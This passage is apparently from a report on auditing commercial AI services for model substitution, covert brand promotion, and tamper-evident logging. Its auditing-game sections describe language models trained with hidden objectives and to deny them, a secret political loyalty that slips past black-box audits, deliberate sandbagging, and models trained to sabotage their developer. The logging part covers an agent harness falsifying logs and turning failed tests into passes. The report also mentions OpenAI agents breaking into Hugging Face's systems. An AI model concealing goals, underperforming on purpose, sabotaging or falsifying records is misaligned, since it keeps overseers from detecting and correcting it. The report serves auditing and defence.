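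The audit also covers only tokens the customer can see. Many models reason at length before answering, and providers bill for that reasoning while showing at most a summary. In 2025, Sun and colleagues measured between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models. They also tested whether an outsider could predict the length of the reasoning, using a model that reveals it. The predictions came within 25% of the true length less than a third of the time. When most of the billed tokens are hidden, the customer has to rely on the provider's count for them.

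### What these tests miss

Every identity test needs a reference the customer trusts. For a closed model this is the developer's own service, so the test cannot show whether the developer has itself quantized or replaced the model. Customers can partly make up for this by storing answers from the day they chose the model and comparing them with later answers to the same questions. Gao and colleagues designed their test partly for this use. The comparison can show that something has changed, but it cannot distinguish an announced update from a secret one.

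Targeted changes are harder to find than rare ones. A host that used a different model only for questions about washing machines would pass any number of tests about random numbers and Wikipedia articles. A business should therefore test with questions like those its customers ask. Encouragingly, when Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training on computer code, their test detected the change from the way the model continued Wikipedia articles. Training a model for one purpose tends to cause detectable changes in its other output, though a careful provider might cause fewer.

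A provider that recognises a test can use the named model only while the test lasts. Tests that resemble ordinary traffic and continue throughout the contract are harder to recognise than a single check before signing. Special hardware, such as Apple uses in its Private Cloud Compute, would prove which model is answering, but the provider has to install it.

Passing all these tests would show only that the named model is answering. The developer may still have trained that model to favour certain brands, and detecting that takes different methods.

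### Paying providers to be honest

Payment rules could reduce providers' incentive to substitute models. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a customer who divides T questions among several providers, one at a time. Each provider can use a cheaper model or pad its answers as much as it likes.

The customer can choose and pay providers in a way that provably leaves a provider very little to gain from dishonesty. For any ε between 0 and ½, the most a provider can gain over a series of T questions grows no faster than T^(1−ε) × log T. The possible gain per question therefore shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, but slowly. With ε = 0.4, going from ten thousand questions to a million cuts the limit per question only about fourfold.

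Under Cao and colleagues' scheme, the customer gets roughly the value that the second-best provider could have offered. The best provider keeps its advantage over the runner-up, as the winner of a second-price auction does, and would risk losing that reward by cheating. They also prove that no other scheme can guarantee the customer substantially more in the long run.

The scheme assumes real competition and a customer with a long series of questions who can move them between providers. A shop that has built its assistant around one company's model cannot do this. Paying for quality also requires the customer to judge it, which a small shop may find as hard as identifying the model. Apart from the proofs, the evidence so far comes from simulations based on real services, not from a working market.

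The scheme could discourage a host from selling a weak model as a strong one, because customers can eventually tell that the answers are worse. It would do much less against covert promotion. If an assistant persuades a buyer to choose the shop's own washing machine, the buyer may be happy with the advice, and the provider would still collect its full reward.

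## Searching a model for a hidden agenda

Kuppa, Nicholls and Le-Khac (2024) were among the first to treat the provider as the attacker, in *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM Service Providers*. In one experiment, they acted as the operator of a search assistant and tried to make its answers cite content they had planted. They scored how heavily the answers cited that content across 70 questions in seven categories. The manipulation raised the score in six categories, including one where it rose from 0 to 33, and left it at about 12 in the seventh.

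Another experiment gave a model's text a more authoritative tone. The method scored 0.23 on an index of how far the style had moved toward the target, compared with 0.12 for just asking the model to write that way. The paper calls this a 23% success rate, but the index measures the size of a shift and does not count successes. The headline figure of a 37% rise in citations also doesn't match the paper's own table, where the average score more than doubled. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-J-6B, are also old and small. The paper's description of the threat is more useful than its numbers.

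### Judging answers one at a time

The obvious way to look for such manipulation is to have a second language model read the answers and flag suspicious ones. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested ten such judges on "hidden intentions", covert patterns of influence that may have been planned by a developer or produced by accident in training. Their ten categories are commercial manipulation, political manipulation, emotional manipulation, mirroring the user's beliefs, false claims of authority, invented consensus, deliberate vagueness, excessive caution, unsafe code, and disinformation.

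The test set had 4,000 questions with replies from two small open models. Half of the replies contained a manipulation, which was always overt and confined to a single reply. Judges that were told which category to look for classified 76% to 89% of the replies correctly. Without that hint, they classified 55% to 80% correctly.

| Judge | Missed, category known | Wrongly flagged, category known | Missed, category unknown | Wrongly flagged, category unknown |
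|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 4% |

Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, because the researchers counted only one category per reply and a judge may have spotted another, but that doesn't explain the misses. Models that reason at length before answering did no better overall than those that don't. Simpler classifiers, which compare a text with known examples, relied too much on surface patterns. The judges date from 2025, and current models would probably do better, but even a good judge has trouble when manipulation is rare.

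Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of the manipulated answers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The detector would catch 90 manipulated answers and flag 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its 5,085 flags would be correct. At two minutes a flag, a reviewer would need about 170 hours to read them all. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest answers. None of the ten judges came close to that rate.

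Srivastav and colleagues make the same point with GPT-4.1's results on excessive caution, where it caught 99% of cases and wrongly flagged 24% of the other replies. If 5% of answers were manipulated, about 18% of its flags would be right, which is poor. The paper puts this figure at 2%, but that would be the result if 0.5% of answers were manipulated.

They also looked for the ten patterns in models already in use, asking three models five questions per category. Every model produced at least one answer that human annotators assigned to the category. Such text does occur, then, but it is weak evidence of an agenda. The printed example of commercial manipulation comes from a very small model that was asked to choose between two makes of car. It wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which looks more like a garbled sentence than a sales pitch.

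### Testing the model instead of its answers

An auditor can tell that a model is slanted if flags are more common than they would be with an honest model, even without identifying which answers are slanted.

Counting flags doesn't help if the 100 manipulated answers could be about anything. An honest model would get about 5,000 flags and the manipulated one about 5,085, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 70. Now suppose all 100 are among 1,000 answers about washing machines. An honest model would get about 50 flags on those answers, give or take 7. The manipulated one would get about 135, of which 90 are real and 45 false. The auditor still can't tell which 90 are real, but can be sure that something is wrong.

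To find a hidden agenda, an auditor has to guess the right topic and know how an honest model would score on it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, apply this approach to ideological steering. They choose a topic, put many related questions to the service and look for shifts in the answers as a whole, so the method works on closed systems. For brands, Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, suggests asking a model many times to compare brand A with brand B, and then B with A, to see whether one brand keeps winning regardless of the order and the facts.

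An auditor of the appliance shop's assistant could also swap the brand names on two machines' specifications. If the recommendation follows the name instead of the machine, the assistant favours the brand. The preference may be innocent, since a model can pick up a brand's good reputation from thousands of reviews. But that explanation is less likely if the assistant favours the shop's own little-known brand, and the shop should then explain the preference.

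### When nobody knows whom the model favours

A careful developer could make the preference appear only for certain users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), three models of different sizes learned to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

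Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only text, with five techniques and different amounts of advance knowledge. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found nothing. Knowing what triggered the loyalty didn't help. Once they knew the politician's name, the best combination of technique and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, but many combinations still revealed nothing. Each combination had only 30 attempts, so those that revealed nothing might still succeed at a low rate.

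Even an automated auditor with full knowledge needed a comparison to interpret its results. It drew the behaviour out of the trained models in 40% to 50% of its runs, but it got similar-looking answers from an untrained copy of the smallest model in 70%. Comparing responses to different politicians' names worked better. In one test of this kind on the medium-sized model, the loyalty appeared 18% of the time with the name of the politician the model was loyal to and 4% to 8% of the time with other names.

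These results are less discouraging for shopping assistants, because the brands that a hidden agenda might favour are mostly in the catalogue. The auditor still has to guess which customers see the preference. With 20 brands and 50 kinds of customer, there are 1,000 combinations. Collecting 160 answers with the true names and 160 with swapped names for each combination would take 320,000 answers, which a regulator could afford. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about 50 combinations would look suspicious by chance, and the auditor would have to retest those with new questions. The search would still miss a preference that depended on a condition nobody had thought of.

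Looking at the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate a random sample of 100 for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven with the highest rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was, which is enough to start an investigation.

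But encouragement to political violence is easy to notice in training data. If a few thousand friendly product comparisons all ended with the same brand, each would look like ordinary shopping advice, and an auditor would have to count brands across the whole collection to notice the bias. Lamerton and Roger also warn that other researchers have passed traits to models through data that looks entirely harmless.

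### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden goal and other teams try to identify it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the hidden goal was to exploit known biases in the system that scored the model's answers during training, and the model had learned not to reveal this. Three of the four teams found the goal.

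The losing team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* A winning team had the model's weights and training data. Google DeepMind attributes the success mainly to samples of the training data. The game cannot show how much the weights and the data each contributed, because there were only four teams and the losing team had neither.

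Games played by human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator and gave it 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, subtle self-promotion and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked.

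The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the chat format. A consumer chat window doesn't allow this, so an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation even for a method that doesn't look inside the model.

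Tools that looked inside the model were mostly disappointing. One that was supposed to make models more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, because the models started reporting faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. Other tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to interpret.

The results also depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against disclosure, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Since a dishonest developer would choose the harder method, the 58% is probably too optimistic for real cases, although a stronger investigator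 than the small model used might do better.

Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported an improved version of the honesty tool. In the models that had learned from documents, it raised the share of hidden behaviours found from 42–44% without the tool to 83–91% with it. These are the easier models, but the size of the improvement makes access to a model's internals look much more useful than it did in AuditBench. Because tools can improve this much in two months, a regulation that prescribed particular ones would go out of date quickly.

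Developers also use such methods on their own models. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated tester found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both harmless ones. The test was easier because the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

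Some auditing games are harder than they have to be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which the altered models deliberately did poorly on tests, barred auditors from working out which original model an altered one came from. But many products run on a modified open model, and an auditor can download the original and compare the two. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which comparing a model's internal numbers before and after extra training revealed the subject of that training significantly better than questioning the model did.

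### Steering while the model writes

An auditor who inspects the weights and the training data can still miss a slant, because the provider can add it while the model is writing. Camargo examines this possibility for paid influence, which the paper calls "probability placement". The provider's software can change the model's probabilities for the next token before it picks one:

served probability ∝ model's probability × e^(steering score)

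Suppose the model would recommend the shop's own brand 30% of the time and a rival 70% of the time. A steering score of ln(0.45/0.30) ≈ 0.41 for the own brand and ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ −0.24 for the rival changes this to 45% and 55%. The weights and the system prompt stay the same.

Another developer could have trained a model that gives 45% and 55% without any steering. The two services would then produce answers with exactly the same probabilities, so no one could tell them apart by asking questions, however many they asked. Camargo proves this for any set of probabilities the provider might want, as long as the original model gives every desired token some chance. Outsiders can therefore show that a service favours a brand, but not whether the cause is training, a hidden instruction or steering during generation.

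Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers this way, but companies already use the same technique to watermark text. They adjust token probabilities to leave a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written.

A shop needs to know the cause of biased advice to decide whether to complain to the model's developer or to the host, though the cause makes little difference to the customer who received the advice. If the model is open, the shop can partly answer this by comparing the service with its own copy of the model, as in a test for model substitution. If the copy doesn't show the same bias, the host has probably changed something.

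Whether the cause is training or steering also determines what an auditor has to inspect. A trained preference stays in the weights, where an auditor can look for it months later, but a provider can switch steering on for one country or one week and switch it off during an audit. Camargo therefore argues for auditing the whole service as it runs, with a signed record of every change to the steering rules.

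Access to a running model's internal numbers might also help an auditor identify steering that adds a fixed pattern to those numbers, the method Pradhan and colleagues used to reverse a model's advice. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this kind of steering almost certainly puts the model in a state that no prompt could have produced, and reports supporting evidence from three widely used models. In principle, an auditor could therefore distinguish it from a hidden prompt. Nobody has yet turned the proof into a practical audit, and the auditor would depend on the provider for recordings from the live service.

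### Who should get which access

Providers object that deeper access would expose trade secrets and personal data, so it matters how much each kind of access adds. Goyal and colleagues measured this on three tasks. When the task was to estimate how differently a small model treated two groups of people, asking more questions and using a larger analysis model helped more than examining the small model's internals. A brand preference is similar, because it is also a difference in average answers. Outside researchers and business customers with ordinary access can therefore measure it, if they can afford enough questions and the terms of service allow the test.

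Deeper access mattered most when the developer cheated during the audit by returning the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, no matter how many answers they saw. Seeing the model's internal layers helped, but the detector was still far from reliable on average. The models tested were small classifiers, not language models.

The third task was to detect lies in four language models that had been told to deceive. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. With 100 conversations and one internal layer, the average was 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without internal access. More layers added almost nothing for most models, so a provider could offer auditors one layer and keep the weights private. But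 a detector with full access that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned from averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, so a good laboratory score is weak evidence that a detector will catch a new kind of deception.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model without the provider watching, alter its internals and compare versions. Few providers of closed models will share their weights, so the realistic candidates are evaluators who work on the provider's premises. Goyal and colleagues cite an arrangement of this kind that Anthropic announced with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. They caution that such evaluators will be few and less independent than outside auditors, who are more numerous but see less.

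An auditor who is worried about a planted preference should get access to the training data first, given the results of the auditing game and of Lamerton and Roger. The auditor could search the data on the provider's machines and take away only the findings, so the provider doesn't have to hand over a copy. The auditor also needs proof that the data is complete, because an insider who planted examples may have deleted them afterwards, as in the case Jin and colleagues describe.

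Of these sources, only internal records can show whether anyone wanted the slant. A preference that a model absorbed from product reviews can look exactly like one that a sponsor paid for. The contracts, training rewards and release decisions that would test OpenAI's promise about ads can also show which it is. Regulators, courts and attorneys general are the natural choice to review these records because they can punish a company that withholds them.

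Auditors who depend on the provider's consent may get much less access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, which the evaluation group METR published in August. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A regulator or large customer that wants an audit for hidden preferences should agree on the terms with the provider before anything goes wrong, including the right to question the live model and to publish the result.

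## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

An auditor who investigates a suspicious answer months later has to rely on records that the provider kept and could have edited. A customer who complains that a shop's AI assistant pushed the shop's own brand has at most a screenshot, which is easy to forge. Courts already face this problem. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American lawsuits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted chatbot conversations as evidence. To prove such a conversation is genuine, courts still rely on seized devices, admissions or trust in the platform's own logs.

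A receipt would be better evidence. It is a signed statement that ties one request to one answer and to the declared configuration. The AEX proposal (Guan, March 2026) covers the request and the answer but little of the configuration.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. AEX uses a standard formula called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. Anyone who keeps the hash of an answer can therefore check later whether a copy of that answer is unchanged.

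A digital signature shows who vouched for a text. The signer creates it with a secret number, called the private key, and anyone can check it with a matching number, called the public key. The check fails if a single character of the text has changed. If it succeeds, somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, so the signer can hardly deny it afterwards.

### How AEX signs an answer

Suppose the shop's app sends the washing-machine question to a host that supports AEX. The app adds a field asking for a receipt, along with a random number that makes the receipt unique. It can also mark the receipt as required. A host that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an ordinary answer.

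The app also chooses how much of its request the receipt must cover. The strictest setting covers the whole request. Looser settings let a gateway add harmless fields, such as a tracking number, without invalidating the receipt. If the app lists only certain fields, the receipt also records which of them were absent, so nobody along the way can add one undetected.

The host hashes the request and the finished answer, then signs a statement containing both hashes. The signer can also be a gateway or an isolated program on special hardware. The customer has to decide which signers to trust.

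A trusted intermediary that changes the request signs its own receipt containing the request's hashes from before and after the change. The next intermediary starts from the second hash. The chain must begin with the request the shop sent and end with the one the host says it executed. Edits to the answer work the same way. The source signs its original answer, and each company that redacts or reformats it signs the hashes from before and after its edit.

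Most assistants display an answer piece by piece. AEX hashes each piece together with its position and adds it to a running total:

running hash = SHA-256(previous running hash, hash of the new piece)

The running hash's starting value comes from the request. If someone drops, inserts or reorders a piece, the final value changes. The host can also sign the running hash partway through, so that if the connection breaks, the app can still verify the text received up to that signature. AEX forbids these interim signatures when an intermediary edits the answer, because the customer then receives different pieces from the ones the source signed. In that case the app can verify only the complete answer.

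Finally, the app recomputes both hashes from what it sent and received, checks every signature, and checks that each link in the chain starts where the previous one ended. These checks let the app distinguish, for example, an altered answer from one that broke off early.

These checks took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds for a streamed answer that an intermediary had edited. Guan ran each of five scenarios 20 times on one computer, with a simulator in place of a model, so the figures don't show how AEX would perform at a large provider.

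### What an AEX receipt leaves open

According to Guan, a receipt can be valid even if the answer is false or the provider used different model weights. It can also be valid if the provider used hidden prompts, private retrieval or policy text on its servers, or if an intermediary made an edit that was permitted but unreasonable.

A receipt for a permitted edit contains only hashes and a label, such as "normalize-openai-chat/v1". A gateway could add the instruction "prefer the sponsor's machines" under that label, and the chain would still verify. The shop would know which company had changed its request, but not how. An auditor could demand the changed text and use the hash to check whether the gateway had handed over the right text.

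The receipt also protects the shop more than its customers. Customers cannot recompute the hash because the request the host signs includes the shop's system prompt, which they never see. But if an auditor later obtains the prompt with the line about the shop's own brand, the host's signature can prove that the shop used that prompt that day.

AEX would help most against dishonest resellers. If the developer signs its original answers, a reseller that substitutes a small model cannot produce the developer's signature, so the customer can detect the substitution by checking the signature, without statistical tests.

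Wang and Tian (2026) extend the idea to routing in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*. The customer states in advance which hosts a gateway may use and when it may switch, for example "use host B only if host A times out". An isolated program inside the gateway enforces the rule and signs a record of every attempt, the charge and the answer. A gateway that goes straight to the cheaper host B fails the check, even though B is on the list. In controlled measurements, this added less than half a millisecond to almost all requests, and a prototype completed 30 live requests on Amazon's cloud. The customer has to trust the hardware, as with Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

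### A log that exposes later edits

A receipt protects a single answer. To reconstruct what an assistant did over several months, investigators need a log, and they need to know that nobody has rewritten it. The simplest protection is to put the hash of the previous entry into each new one. Here are three entries from the shop's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
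|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Prompt 12 goes live | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | 09:05 Prompt 13 goes live: "recommend our own brand" | 4f1a | 9c3e |
| 3 | 09:20 Answer 7781 sent under prompt 13 | 9c3e | 07bd |

Each entry's hash covers its text and the previous entry's hash. If the shop later changes the quotation in entry 2 to "be friendly", the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e251. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, 9c3e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

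The shop could also rewrite entry 3 to contain e251. The log would then be consistent again, but the hash of entry 3 would no longer be 07bd. Only someone who had kept the old hash could notice the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs the decisions of AI agents, therefore lets its operator deposit the latest hash elsewhere. Without such a deposit, outsiders still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that a company runs for itself.

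Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because it involves every later entry. A tree-shaped log, or Merkle tree, avoids this. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The customer combines these with the hash of entry 3 and should get the root.

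Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof that an answer is in it. For a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and the customer doesn't have to see anyone else's entries. A similar proof, of at most 21 hashes for a log of that size, shows that today's log still contains all of last month's entries, unchanged.

The web already relies on such logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates issued to an impostor. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

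Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. A dishonest operator can also show different versions of the log to different people. Customers can discover this only by comparing the roots they have received. Xing and colleagues' system does this automatically among a user's own devices.

### What the shop's log should contain

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) examined the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs in April 2026. These systems exposed parts of a useful record, such as the service tier or the web searches made, but none offered a complete receipt that a customer could keep with an answer.

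Schmalbach proposes a standard set of fields, including the model requested, the model that answered, any switch to a backup and the tools used. The record should also state what did not happen, because "no fallback" is useful information, and it should mark and explain anything the provider has withheld. The proposed fields don't include the system prompt's version or paid placements, which matter most for covert promotion. For each answer, the shop's assistant should record at least the following:

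| Field | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Arrival of the question and dispatch of the answer | Which prompt and advertising campaigns were active |
| Model | Version requested and version that answered | Model substitution |
| System prompt | Version and hash of the complete text, including anything the host added | Hidden instructions |
| Retrieved sources | Every page or catalogue entry found, a hash of its text, and whether the model received it | A one-sided selection |
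| Routing | Each host tried and the reason for any switch | Undeclared hosts |
| Filters | Each filter's version, and hashes of the text before and after it | Late edits to the answer |
| Paid placements | Every paid item considered, who paid, and whether it entered the model's input | Paid influence on the answer |
| Answer | A hash of the final text | Whether a disputed copy is genuine |

The log should also cover decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording who approved each dataset, model and release, for what purpose and with what exceptions. An investigator could then see who approved prompt 13 without relying on the shop's memory.

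### Who should hold the log

The provider has to keep the full record because nobody else sees all of it. But the provider also decides what goes into the log, and can rewrite the whole log if nothing has been deposited with an outside party.

The shop should receive a signed receipt for every answer and keep its own copies of the questions and answers. The shop can then prove what it received without the host's help, though it still cannot read the host's internal fields. A shopper could have similar protection. In the system designed by Xing and colleagues, the user and the service both sign the state of the user's account, so neither can alter an old conversation without the other. For 21 kilobytes of text, the extra data increased storage by 0.9%.

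A third party can hold only the root of the log, which the provider might deposit every hour. This costs almost nothing and exposes no conversations, but it protects only against rewriting. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest a ledger run by a neutral party that collects entries from several companies, so investigators could work without the provider's cooperation. However, a full copy of everyone's conversations would attract thieves, and somebody would have to pay to maintain it. For an ordinary shop, it seems enough for the host to keep the full log, the shop to keep its receipts, and an outsider to hold the roots.

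### False and missing entries

A chain of hashes can reveal later edits to a log, but not an entry that a company falsified when first writing it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the program running the agent, then made the program falsify the log. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified correctly in all 28 runs.

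A separate log of the traffic between the program and the model exposed all 28 lies. In a later test, with the rules for comparing the two logs fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found real gaps in the records of a widely used agent program, which had omitted some of the model's replies because it rejected them and left no sign that anything was missing.

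The host of the shop's assistant could already keep a second record, because it receives everything the shop's app sends, including the system prompt. Its copy would reveal a line about own-brand products that the shop had left out of its log. Dai and colleagues retrieved one model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the separate log exactly. But no outsider records what a developer adds on its own servers.

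Two logs can also match because both contain the same false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the agent's log received them, so the log of model traffic contained the false results too. Only a record of the programs that had run on the machine revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the shop gives its model a false noise rating for a rival's washing machine, comparing the shop's log with the host's will not reveal the error, and an auditor will need the manufacturer's data sheet to find it.

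Missing receipts cause a similar problem with bills. A reseller can submit one genuine receipt twice and leave out another, and every receipt will still pass inspection. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reseller and the model's host jointly sign each handover. An auditor can then spot the missing call if either party provides its copy directly, but not if both destroy their copies.

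Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises buyers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. For an agent that sends emails, this could be the log of a mail gateway that another team at the same company runs. Zhao also proves that a single authenticated exception can disprove a claim about every action, but that confirming the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any exception. OpenAI's promise about ads binds the whole company, so a log kept by another of its teams would not be independent. OpenAI's internal logs could reveal a paid product in the model's input, but they could not by themselves confirm that there had been none.

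### Bad instructions and the cost of logging

A log can also be complete and accurate while the assistant steers customers. If prompt 13 promotes the shop's own brand and the log records it, every check will still pass. Schmalbach concedes that "a receipt cannot make a bad route good." Somebody with the power to act has to read the log, and regulators and auditors can do so only if they have a right to see it.

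Such a log would still be valuable as written evidence of what the shop intended. A shop that knows this may train the preference into the model instead, so the log should also cover training, as Ojewale and colleagues propose.

Cost is a weaker objection. If the shop's assistant answers 100,000 questions a day and each record takes two kilobytes, a year's log fills about 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Copies of retrieved web pages take more space, but the shop can store each version once and refer to it by its hash. The scheme that Du and colleagues tested takes longer than AEX, at 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, but the service handled at least 94% of its normal traffic. The larger expense is probably paying staff to build the system, control access to it and answer questions about it.

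### Privacy

People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a permanent log of every conversation could do more harm than the steering it is meant to expose. The usual answer is to log hashes instead of the text.

A hash can fail to hide a user's question, because many questions are short and predictable. Someone who suspects that a neighbour asked "How do I file for divorce?" can hash that sentence and look for a match. Guan therefore recommends including a random number in each request. Mixing a value into the text before hashing it has the same effect, as long as that value stays secret.

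The European Data Protection Board published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. Under these guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, a hash of personal data is still personal data even with a secret value mixed in, and a plain hash is generally not enough protection on a public blockchain. The guidelines concern blockchains, but the same reasoning seems to apply to any permanent log that outsiders can copy.

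A provider can delete old conversations without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* erases the stored text after a set period and keeps the rest of the entry. Each entry's hash is computed from a hash of the text rather than the text itself, so the chain can still be verified. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, encrypts the contents of entries and can disclose them one at a time. A provider with a system like this could comply with a court order about one conversation without opening the others.

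The conflict with auditing remains, because an auditor who receives only hashes can confirm a disputed answer but cannot compare the wording of many answers to find a slant. The bias in the bookshop experiments became clear only when researchers compared many descriptions in this way.

Keeping different records for different lengths of time would reduce the conflict. System prompts, model versions and payment records contain little personal data, so the shop and its host can keep them for years. An auditor can then use an old prompt and the matching model to test that version of the assistant with new questions. The provider could delete conversations after about three months, unless a complaint or court order requires it to keep them or the law sets a longer minimum, as European law does for some high-risk systems.

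## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software ran

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run models too large for its phones, tablets and computers. A chip in the server reports which software is running, and the user's phone sends nothing until it has checked the report. This evidence comes from hardware rather than from a log the company keeps itself. A company can falsify an entry in its own log while writing it, and a chain of hashes will not reveal that.

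A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a running program from the machine's owner, so that even an administrator with full control should not be able to read or change what the program is doing. Remote attestation is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software it is running. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs the measurement with a private key tied to the chip. The report usually also contains a public key that belongs to the running program. Anyone who encrypts a message with that key knows that only the measured program can read it.

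Apple applies these ideas to a whole server. It uses its own chips and a stripped-down version of the iPhone's operating system, without the tools administrators normally use to log in.

### One request, step by step

Apple's account of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes what happens when the model on an iPhone cannot handle a user's request, perhaps to compare the warranties in three long e-mails about washing machines.

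The phone builds a request containing the prompt, the chosen model and the model's settings. It then queries a load balancer, a computer that spreads work over many servers, to find out which servers are free. The load balancer does not receive the user's identity. A relay at another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.

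The phone now checks each server that the load balancer suggests. A certificate shows that Apple inspected the hardware before putting it into service. The attestation gives a measurement of the server's software, which the phone compares with a public, tamper-evident log of Apple's releases. For example, if the log contains only releases 5d0a and 71bc (invented hashes, shortened) and a server reports e9f2, the phone will not use that server.

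The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can decrypt it. The relay and the load balancer forward the request but cannot read it. One of the servers decrypts it, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data. The server cannot load new code while it is running, and it has no general-purpose log that a conversation could leak into.

### What outside researchers can inspect

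Apple records the measurement of every release in the log and publishes the software within 90 days. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download a release, check that the log is consistent, and run and modify the server software in a simulated server to see how it works. The tools run on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple also publishes source code for some key components, including the program on the phone that checks attestations. It pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover. Such a flaw would be especially useful for secretly changing answers.

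Outsiders do find flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that Apple awarded one of the company's researchers $150,000 for finding one. A matching measurement shows which software is running, but that software may contain mistakes, so the match gives little assurance unless somebody has examined the software.

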